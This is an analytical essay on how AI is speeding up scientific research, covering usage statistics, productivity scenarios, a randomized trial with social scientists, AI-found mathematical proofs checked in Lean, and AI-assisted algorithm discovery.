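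Computer science accounted for 11.9% of sessions in the ordinary Claude app, followed by engineering with 8.4% and medicine with 7.7%. The lead was much larger in Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs programs by itself. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field made up 32.7% of Claude Code's research sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning, 1.2% of researchers, accounted for 15.2% of those sessions. Chemists and medical researchers made up a smaller share of Claude use than of the world's researchers.

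Computational biology, computational neuroscience and robotics also stood out for heavy use, although they are not digital from end to end. Researchers in these fields can hand programming and analysis to AI long before anyone automates the rest of their pipeline.

Scientists' use of Claude doesn't match how they divide their research time. Data analysis takes 27.6% of their time but made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code. Writing and communication take 16% of their time and made up 32% of Claude sessions. Gathering data takes the most time, at 28.6%, but made up under 12% of sessions in both products. In the survey, scientists rated generating ideas and gathering data as the two most important activities, but generating ideas accounted for only 4.2% of Claude sessions (Radar Digital, *Anthropic*, 2026) and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions.

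Other companies' data are broadly similar. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists using OpenAI's ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

Anthropic's researchers also ranked tasks by how well AI should be able to do them. The top fifth, which includes plotting data and running statistical tests, made up two to four times as large a share of Claude sessions as of working time. Hardly anyone used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. A task's rank correlated at 0.78 with its suitability for reinforcement learning, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. That would fit the idea that AI improves fastest where programs can check the answers. But language models produced both the ranking and the suitability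 scores, so the correlation may partly come from similarities in how the models scored tasks.

### From two times to sixteen

The study then asks how much more research a fixed budget would buy under different assumptions. The authors call the results scenarios, not forecasts.

In the first scenario, every scientist makes full use of AI's current abilities. Depending on the field, AI could take over 27% to 52% of research hours, with a median of 38%. Output would rise to 2.02 times its present level in statistics, 1.96 in computer science and 1.41 in chemistry. A simple calculation gets close to these figures. According to 新智元, a researcher in the model costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and 0.2 hours of agent time replace an hour of human work, so AI does that hour's work for $6. If AI replaces 52% of human hours at that price, the same research costs 51% as much as before,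 and the same budget buys 1.95 times as much research.

The lowest multiples are 1.35 for the arts and 1.36 for anthropology. Both are below chemistry, although the arts involve little laboratory work. The arts gain the least in this scenario because AI is not good enough at interpretation. At present, a field's speedup seems to depend at least as much on what AI can do well as on whether the field needs a laboratory.

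Physical work becomes the deciding factor in how much a field speeds up only as AI improves. In an intermediate scenario, AI automates 75% of non-physical work, and output rises nearly eightfold in computer science, about sevenfold in statistics, and two- to threefold in laboratory and medical fields. In the last scenario, AI does all non-physical work, and output reaches 15 to 16 times its present level in computer science, statistics and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take about 40% of researchers' time.

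The well-known 16-fold figure is just the ratio of two prices, $95 for people and $6 for AI. Once AI does all the work in a field, the same budget buys about 16 times as much research. In this calculation, more capable AI increases output only if it also lowers the cost. For the laboratory field, putting f = 0.4 and the same price ratio into Jones's formula at θ = −1 gives 3.3, which is inside the range that Anthropic published. If the price of AI halved, the fully automated field's output would rise from 16 to 32 times its present level, while the laboratory field's would rise only from 3.3 to 3.9 times.

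A sixteenfold speedup is probably too high an estimate for most of the fields that get it. Radar Digital points out that the model does not fully count the quality of the hypotheses, or spending on equipment and materials. One such expense is computing power for large experiments, which can be substantial in machine learning. The last scenario also gives history and the arts about the same multiple as mathematics, because it distinguishes fields only by how much physical work they need. Finding people to judge sixteen times as many interpretations of the French Revolution would probably be much harder than checking sixteen times as many proofs, which a proof checker could do.

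About 40% of the surveyed scientists expected AI to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030 and about 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. Most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already knew AI well, so their answers may not represent scientists in general.

### A trial with social scientists

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports what happened when some researchers got access to AI, whereas scenarios describe what would happen if researchers used it for everything it can do. Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers recruited quantitative social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. The recruitment notice described the trial as a study at MIT, with accounts donated by Anthropic.

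After six months, the group with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. It had submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, but this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −6.4% to +14.5%; Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*). Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, graded the papers and found no difference in quality.

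This trial is much better evidence than most on AI and research productivity. It had 560 people in its control group, the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, and about 80% of participants answered the last survey. But participants reported their own output, and people who have just received a free research assistant may be more inclined to say they have started something.

The 248 researchers in the study who already used coding agents before it began started 24% more projects than non-users and posted 27% more papers, with higher quality scores. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), an earlier survey of the same population, found that users posted roughly 75% more working papers than others in their discipline and career stage. If the tools had caused differences that large, the randomized trial should have picked up some sign of them. It is more likely that productive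 researchers adopted the tools first.

Publication delay must be part of the reason the extra projects did not lead to extra papers, because an empirical project that began in spring is rarely a paper by autumn, with or without AI. But delay does not explain everything. Most researchers also have older projects that are nearly finished, and an agent that runs robustness checks should help to finish them. The outcome measure also included working papers, which authors can post without waiting for a journal.

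Weak uptake explains a good deal more, because the group given free access used AI only somewhat more than the control group. During the six months, 42% of that group used AI for analysis, against 35% of the control group. The figures were 34% and 25% for data cleaning, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks. Free access lasted only two months, after which 31% of the group that had received it paid for a subscription, as did 14% of the control group. The share of surveyed social scientists who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October.

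That comparison could reveal little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one researcher in ten took up Claude Code because of the trial and did data analysis twice as fast. If analysis takes 27.6% of research time, as in Anthropic's figures for science as a whole, Amdahl's law gives those researchers a speedup of 16%. Averaged over the whole group, the gain is 1.6%, far too small for a trial of this size to detect. The confidence interval for papers even includes a gain as large as the 14% in projects.

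By the same reasoning, the 14% looks rather high. If the whole effect came from an extra tenth of the group, those researchers must have more than doubled the number of projects they started. Perhaps access also helped people who would otherwise have used a chatbot, or made it easy to start projects they would never have tried before. Some of the effect may also be due to chance.

Other bottlenecks probably matter too, although the trial cannot isolate them. An agent can clean a dataset and run a first analysis in an afternoon, which is often enough work to count as a project. The researcher still has to decide whether the result means anything, deal with the data's defects, and write an argument that holds up in a seminar. After Jones's talk, Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed and Jones both said they were the bottleneck in many of their own projects.

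Scientists in other fields describe something similar. In a survey of over 600 of them by Google and its collaborators, respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for help verifying AI output (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). Jones's model would lead us to expect this when the early stages of research become easier and the later ones do not.

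Following the same social scientists for another two years would help separate the explanations. The extra projects should start to appear as papers if publication delay is the main explanation, but many will still be unpublished if the later stages are the bottleneck.

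## Mathematics: from open problem to machine-checked proof

For some mathematical results, the stages after discovery are already the bottleneck. AI systems now produce complete proofs, and computers can check even an enormous one in about a day. People still do most of the work of explaining proofs and putting them to use.

### The Riemann hypothesis, from statement to proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a well-known formula estimates how many there are up to any given point. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate stays within a tight limit. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In this form, it is that every input at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood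 exceptions.

People wrote the Lean version of this statement before any AI system proved it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Formalizing such statements takes care. For example, the zeta function is infinite at 1, but a Lean function must return a value everywhere, so the formal statement explicitly excludes that point.

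The search for a proof took months. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a smaller new result. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the company, then found a full proof with Claude. Alpöge chose the direction, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where two ideas looked likely to combine, and says Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

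On November 20 Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. All of Mathlib is just under two million lines, according to the Lean website. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was a four-page note but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Checking took about a day. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four in the proof's favour. Experts had already vetted the statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and two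 comparison programs confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks with Claude Code. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independently written checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Buzzard's question about bugs was practical. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that let a bogus proof pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used. The independent checkers therefore added evidence beyond Lean's own check. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of them are mathematically guaranteed not to pass a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

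Any repairs came before the release, since Lean reports gaps while a proof is being written. The work of explaining the proof has barely started. According to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the argument appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of deep links between number theory and other fields. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not recognized the proof as of November 25.

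### What Lean certifies

Lean's chief architect, de Moura, introduces the language with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean it can look like this:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n)
```

The first line defines an odd number as one equal to 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof would follow the second line and relies on the equation (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Lean confirms that every step follows from the definition and from theorems it has already checked.

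If someone forgets the "+ 1", IsOdd describes even numbers. The theorem is still true, because the square of an even number is even, and Lean would accept a proof of it under the name odd_square. Lean does not check that the name matches the ordinary meaning of "odd".

Real cases are harder to spot. Lean functions return arbitrary values for inputs on which they would normally be undefined. For example, dividing by zero gives zero. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites a project whose members discovered midway that this convention had changed their theorem's meaning, even though every proof was still valid.

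Lean also cannot show that a proof written in English is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a short argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on a false factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model's Lean version used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

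Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. To bound one quantity, the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in Lean. These mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper that Lean has not checked. They do not affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own estimates. They also do not show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is.

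The same paper proves that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve for every case. This result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so the examples are a better guide to how often AI will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

### The results of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow of fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with speeds becoming infinite in finite time under a smooth outside force. The search took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Formal verification took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

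Other people had been getting close. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising method for making fluid equations break down, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, extended it to several related equations. In Tao's (2026) explanation, the method adds small, fine ripples to a flow. The flow amplifies each ripple until it takes over, and then the next ripple is added on top. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning which method he and Alpöge were using, and that OpenAI denies this.

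In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again using AI heavily, proved that the equations can break down without any outside force. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu they also proved breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Tao calls the Euler proof human-readable, but says the Navier–Stokes paper needs more work before it is a proper, professionally written proof.

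GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4. The model constructed exotic spheres, which are spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

OpenAI's release of October 6, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is more informative about ordinary research than any of these famous problems. The company posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and published 722 papers in 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another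 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of them.

Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one and each problem got one attempt, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts per published result and 17 per full solution, which puts a full solution at between $1,700 and $17,000. That is well below the $44,000 or more that GPT-6 Astra cost per Erdős problem in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, though the problems may not have been equally hard.

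| Result | What AI did | What people did | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | Found and formalized the proof | Chose the problem | Lean |
| OpenAI's 372 results (October) | Found the proofs, mostly from a single prompt each | Posed about 4,000 problems | Lean for 42%, human readers for the rest |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | Gave heavy assistance | Alpöge and Buckmaster led the work | Lean |
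| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Developed the proof with Alpöge | Alpöge guided the search and others vetted the statement | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres (December) | Constructed the spheres | Posed the question | Lean for the main result |

Companies choose which results to announce, so an outside test is a useful supplement. In First Proof, experts set ten research problems that they have already solved and referee the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes problems that require complete arguments in specialized areas, including at least a couple that had been open for years. Referees judged seven of the ten problems solved at publication quality, at a computing cost of $10 to $1,000 each, according to Collas. Ten problems is a small sample, but no one can leave out the failures.

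### Where the work still slows down

Most open problems lack the kind of vetted formal statement that the Riemann hypothesis already had. Four days after OpenAI's release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Torres notes that in mid-November many of the results had still not gone through Buzzard's tests. Collas would ask who wrote the formal statement and whether they finalized it before the model started. If one system wrote both the statement and the proof, a successful check mostly shows that the two are consistent with each other.

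The other 58% of the October results, about 216, lack a complete Lean proof and need people to check them. That checking had only just begun, but within those four days OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, nearly 5% of all the October results.

This bottleneck looks temporary, because AI systems have become very good at formalization. Buzzard had been leading an effort to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant. Dozens of Claude agents formalized it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But he also said that such AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon", in a statement quoted in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026).

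AI can also find errors in human proofs that nobody has formalized. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

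Lean can't check whether a theorem is new. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found ten existing papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. A model that can find ten obscure papers could also search for existing solutions before a result is announced. An unsuccessful search wouldn't prove that the result is new, just as it doesn't when human authors do the searching.

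Reading is the hardest stage to speed up. At ten pages a day, one person would need 68 years to read the 250,000 pages of the Riemann proof. OpenAI found and formalized its much shorter Navier–Stokes proof in 105 hours. If experts need six months to understand that proof well enough to use its ideas, finding and formalizing it instantly would cut the total time by only about 2%.

The time people need to spend varies greatly from proof to proof. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Tim Gowers and Will Sawin verified the argument, and Sawin sharpened it to show that n^1.014 pairs are possible, according to TensorFeed. By August the result had inspired further work in mathematics and computer science, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in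 mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Critics quoted in Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* object that mathematicians had to extract the proof from a long, messy transcript. That work took weeks or months, while the problem had been open for decades.

AI could write the explanations too. The Euler paper shows that people working with AI can already produce a readable proof of a major result. But Lean cannot check an explanation, so an AI-written guide to the Riemann proof might describe an argument subtly different from the one in the code. An expert would have to compare the two, or ask another model to. This still seems much easier than reading 17 million lines without a guide.

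Formalizing a proof can help people understand it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had a proof so convoluted that he worried he had missed something, and he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it, Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts. Without fully understanding the proof, Johan Commelin's team verified it with only minor corrections and simplified it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding one's way through "the thick jungle that this proof is". But Commelin's team was trying to make the argument clearer as it worked, and nothing pushes a system to do that if it stops as soon as Lean accepts its proof.

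### Theorems or understanding?

Measured by problems solved, 2026 was an extraordinary year. Leech and colleagues report that the October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked most important. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a human who had made the release's partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal".

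Collas thinks this counts the wrong thing. On this view, the product of mathematical work is human understanding, which each reader has to rebuild, and theorems and proofs are a by-product. Producing proofs faster would therefore widen the gap between what has been proved and what anyone understands, and could even do harm. In the 1970s William Thurston proved so much about foliations, a topic in geometry, that within a couple of years colleagues were advising one another to stay out of the field, though Thurston insisted that plenty remained to be discovered.

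Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter saying that the industry's rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An independent advisory group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI refused, saying it needed such tests to develop better tools for science.

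Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, which weakens part of Collas's case. In August, Collas had described the search for counterexamples as the area best suited to machines and the least representative of what mathematicians do. Collas also argues that no AI system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, but concedes that nothing known rules this out. AI can speed up understanding as well as proof, since a doctoral student can now test in an afternoon an idea that once took months to test.

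The argument is strongest on incentives. Universities and funders reward proofs because they can count them, which made more sense when producing a proof usually required understanding it. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which would at least reward the work that is now scarce. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds colleagues generally positive even though they expect their daily work to change.

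For innovation, which side is right depends on how people will use the result. A programmer can run a faster algorithm without reading the proof that it works. But if a theorem is valuable mainly for the method behind it, as with Navier–Stokes, most of its value comes only after someone has extracted that method from the proof.

### From theorem to technology

Most of these theorems have no obvious practical use. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, and Tao thinks a proof of breakdown would not radically change them.

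When a theorem turns out to be useful, the proof is rarely what delays its use. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from its averages along straight lines, which is the mathematics behind the CT scanner. The first CT scan of a patient came 54 years later, in 1971. Allan Cormack, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, had worked out the mathematics again in the 1960s without knowing of Radon's paper. AI might well have spared him that work, but scanners also needed good X-ray detectors and computers, and there were no computers in 1917.

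Compressed sensing reached practical use much faster. Between 2004 and 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Tao and David Donoho proved that one can often reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. Hospitals already had the scanners and computers to use this, but US regulators did not clear a heart-imaging product based on it until 2017. Adapting the method to real machines, testing it and getting approval took most of those years.

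The delay can be far shorter when the theorem is about the product itself. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every input, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. Developers can run that code as soon as the proof is finished.

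## Algorithm design: searching for better programs and scoring them

Algorithm design doesn't always require the slow work of reading proofs. AI systems have been improving algorithms since 2023, and Google runs some of the results in its data centres. But some of the most celebrated algorithms of autumn 2026 would not save anyone time.

### How program search works

Suppose a warehouse wants to pack parcels into as few bins as possible and has to place each parcel before seeing the next. A person writes a simple packing program, and also an evaluator, which runs any such program on sample parcels and counts the bins. An evolutionary program search then runs the propose-and-check loop with a store of many programs instead of a single best one:

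1. The system picks a few programs from a store, favouring those with good scores.
2. A language model reads them and writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it, or rejects it if it crashes or takes too long.
4. The new program joins the store, and weak programs gradually drop out.

If the system always chose the top program, the store would soon fill with near-copies of it. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's system from 2023, therefore splits the store into islands that evolve separately. It periodically clears the weaker islands and restarts them with good programs from the others.

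Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for large cap sets (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2024). A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three positions in each direction, chosen so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, so there are far too many collections to try them all. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The largest cap set it found had 512 points, while the previous best had 496. Searching for a program was easier than searching for the points themselves because a few lines of code can describe a large, regular object.

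FunSearch changed one short function at a time and needed millions of samples from a fairly weak model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole files, uses stronger models and can work with only thousands of samples, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*. They tested it on more than 50 open mathematics problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

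Its successors made the search more efficient. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) needed only about 150 programs to reach a record for packing circles into a square. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) kept training an open model while it worked on a single problem, for a few hundred dollars per problem. By the summer of 2026, many people were asking a general-purpose coding agent to write and run the search program instead of using a dedicated search system.

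### 192 records in nine months

The best public record of what happened next is a table of graphs for the degree–diameter problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some pairs. The problem asks for the largest graph in which no vertex has more than Δ neighbours and every vertex is within D steps of every other. Comellas (2025), in *New results on the degree-diameter problem for undirected graphs*, connects it to the design of computer networks, where each machine has few cables and messages should pass through few links.

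A simple count limits the size. Any vertex has at most Δ neighbours, each of those leads to at most Δ − 1 new vertices, and so on, which gives the Moore bound:

largest possible size ≤ 1 + Δ + Δ(Δ − 1) + … + Δ(Δ − 1)^(D − 1)

For Δ = 3 and D = 2, the bound is 10, and a graph with 10 vertices exists. For Δ = 10 and D = 5, the bound is 73,811, but the largest graph known in 2024 had 13,203 vertices. A program can easily check a proposed record by counting the steps from each vertex to all the others.

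The table covers 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's update log for 2026 up to October 7, across 80 of the 126 entries. By comparison, Comellas, who maintains the table, reported fourteen new record graphs in the roughly twelve years after a May 2013 survey.

The entry for degree 10 and diameter 5 is a good example of what the count includes. The details come from *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs*, the page where UPC, a university in Barcelona, publishes the table.

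| Date | Vertices | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13,203 | Computer search through a family of symmetric graphs |
| August 17, 2026 | 13,734 | Search guided by language models in the same family |
| August 24, 2026 | 14,047 | Search with AI coding agents in the same family |
| September 23, 2026 | 33,397 | A construction from geometry, found with AI coding agents |

The two August records raised the total by 6%, and more computing time on the old method might have done the same. In September Rishabh Rajiv more than doubled the total with a different idea. The construction starts from a highly symmetric graph of 132,860 vertices and merges the vertices that a certain symmetry maps to one another, mostly in groups of four. Charles Delorme merged vertices in a similar way in 1981 for graphs of degree 4, but he used a symmetry that swaps vertices in pairs, and the 132,860-vertex graph has no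 such symmetry. Other contributors soon adapted Rajiv's graph to higher degrees.

The number of records replaced is therefore a poor measure of progress. At degree 14, five records in August raised the largest known graph from 58,095 to 61,307 vertices, and one more in September raised it to 88,452. In November, one contributor raised the degree 11 record by three vertices.

DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the surge, since the log is incomplete for earlier years. Computers had also been finding record graphs long before language models. Comellas (2024), in *Table of large graphs with given degree and diameter*, credits computer methods with roughly half the graphs in the table. There is no mention of AI with the first 2026 record for degree 5 and diameter 5, which Marston Conder sent in January. A burst of new records also attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something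 else, whatever tools they use.

Still, almost every later record on the diameter-5 page names an AI tool, and some contributors used nothing more specialized than the ChatGPT website. Mizuno (2026), in *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem*, improved two records by 18% and 11% that way in June, months before the rush. AI very likely caused much of the rise, but the log can't show how much, because nobody knows how many records the same people would have set without it.

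### Faster on paper

An evaluator can measure how large a graph is or how long a program takes on a given input, but theorists usually want to know how the running time grows as the input grows without limit. If a method takes about n² steps on n numbers, they say its exponent is 2.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest distance between every pair of places on a map of n places, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades researchers found only slight improvements that left both exponents unchanged, and many assumed that no method could lower them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

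The speedup on n numbers is then at most a factor of n^0.0008 for 3SUM and n^0.0005 for shortest paths, if each step takes as long as before.

| Input size n | 3SUM, best-case speedup | Shortest paths, best-case speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| One million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| One billion | 1.7% | 1.0% |

To run twice as fast as the old methods, the new 3SUM method would need about 10^376 numbers, and the shortest-path method about 10^602 places. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. These figures assume that steps in the new and old methods take the same time, which they don't. If the new method's steps took 10% longer, the new 3SUM method would overtake the old one only beyond 10^51 numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the hidden constants as enormous.

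The method is a shortcut for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, when only some entries of the result are needed. Multiplying a tall, thin matrix with N rows and D columns by a matrix with D rows and N columns gives a result with N² entries. If only about N²/√D of them are needed, calculating those one by one takes about N²√D steps, while calculating all of them by the best earlier method takes slightly more than N². The new method splits the calculation into branches, as the earlier one does, but skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. This reduces the number of steps to about N²/D^0.063. The simplest version of the theorem requires N to be at least D^18, so even with D = 10 the first matrix needs at least 10^18 rows.

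Researchers had already proved that 3SUM and shortest paths can be converted into this kind of multiplication, and used this to argue that the multiplication must be hard too. With a faster multiplication, the same conversions give faster algorithms for both problems. They also lower the exponents for many related problems, including one for comparing the structures of RNA molecules. For other problems, the result only removes a reason to think they are hard. For instance, it is now an open question whether a computer can find three points on a line among n points in substantially fewer than n² steps.

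Program search could hardly have found this algorithm, because an evaluator that timed it on real inputs would give it a terrible score, and only a proof can establish the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found it by reasoning, in one session of 16 million output tokens without human input. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on the hardness of a problem related to 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried and failed to exploit another matrix identity in a similar way, then simplified and extended the algorithm. Anthropic had the main results checked in Lean.

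The deterministic algorithm for minimum spanning trees is another large theoretical advance with little room for practical gain. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Finding one without random choices, in time proportional to the number of links, m, was still listed as an open problem in University of Alberta lecture notes from autumn 2025. Khanna, Putterman and Song solved it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), and that their own part was to verify, simplify and explain.

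The best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to m × α, where α is a function that grows extremely slowly. For any network that could physically exist, α is at most 4, according to Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*. So even if each step took no longer than before, the new algorithm would be at most about four times as fast. Since 1995, programmers who accept random choices have had a method that takes linear time on average.

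The theoretical results still matter. For years, people who wanted a faster method for one of these problems had good reason not to try, and now they know that the supposed barrier isn't there. The Star's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since disproved another longstanding hypothesis, that some problems would always be hard to solve quickly, and raises the prospect of radical new efficiencies. These may come, but they would require further algorithms with much larger savings. Theorists have been lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication for decades, but the methods with the lowest exponents are still too cumbersome to use.

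AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result has a similar problem. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 in Volker Strassen's 1969 method. That is 2% fewer multiplications, but a program also spends time adding numbers and moving them around, so it may not run any faster.

### Faster in use

AlphaEvolve's practical savings are also small percentages of very large totals. Google constantly has to decide which machine in its data centres should run which job. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve a short function that ranks the machines for each job, and scored it in a simulator built from records of past workloads. Google then deployed the function across its fleet, where it recovers on average 0.7%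 of the company's computing resources. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be equivalent to adding 7,000 more.

In theory, the new 3SUM method saves more, about 1.6% of the running time on a billion numbers, but Google measured its 0.7% saving on real machines with all overhead included. Google's result was also a few lines of readable code, so engineers could inspect it before relying on it, which would have been much harder with a neural network.

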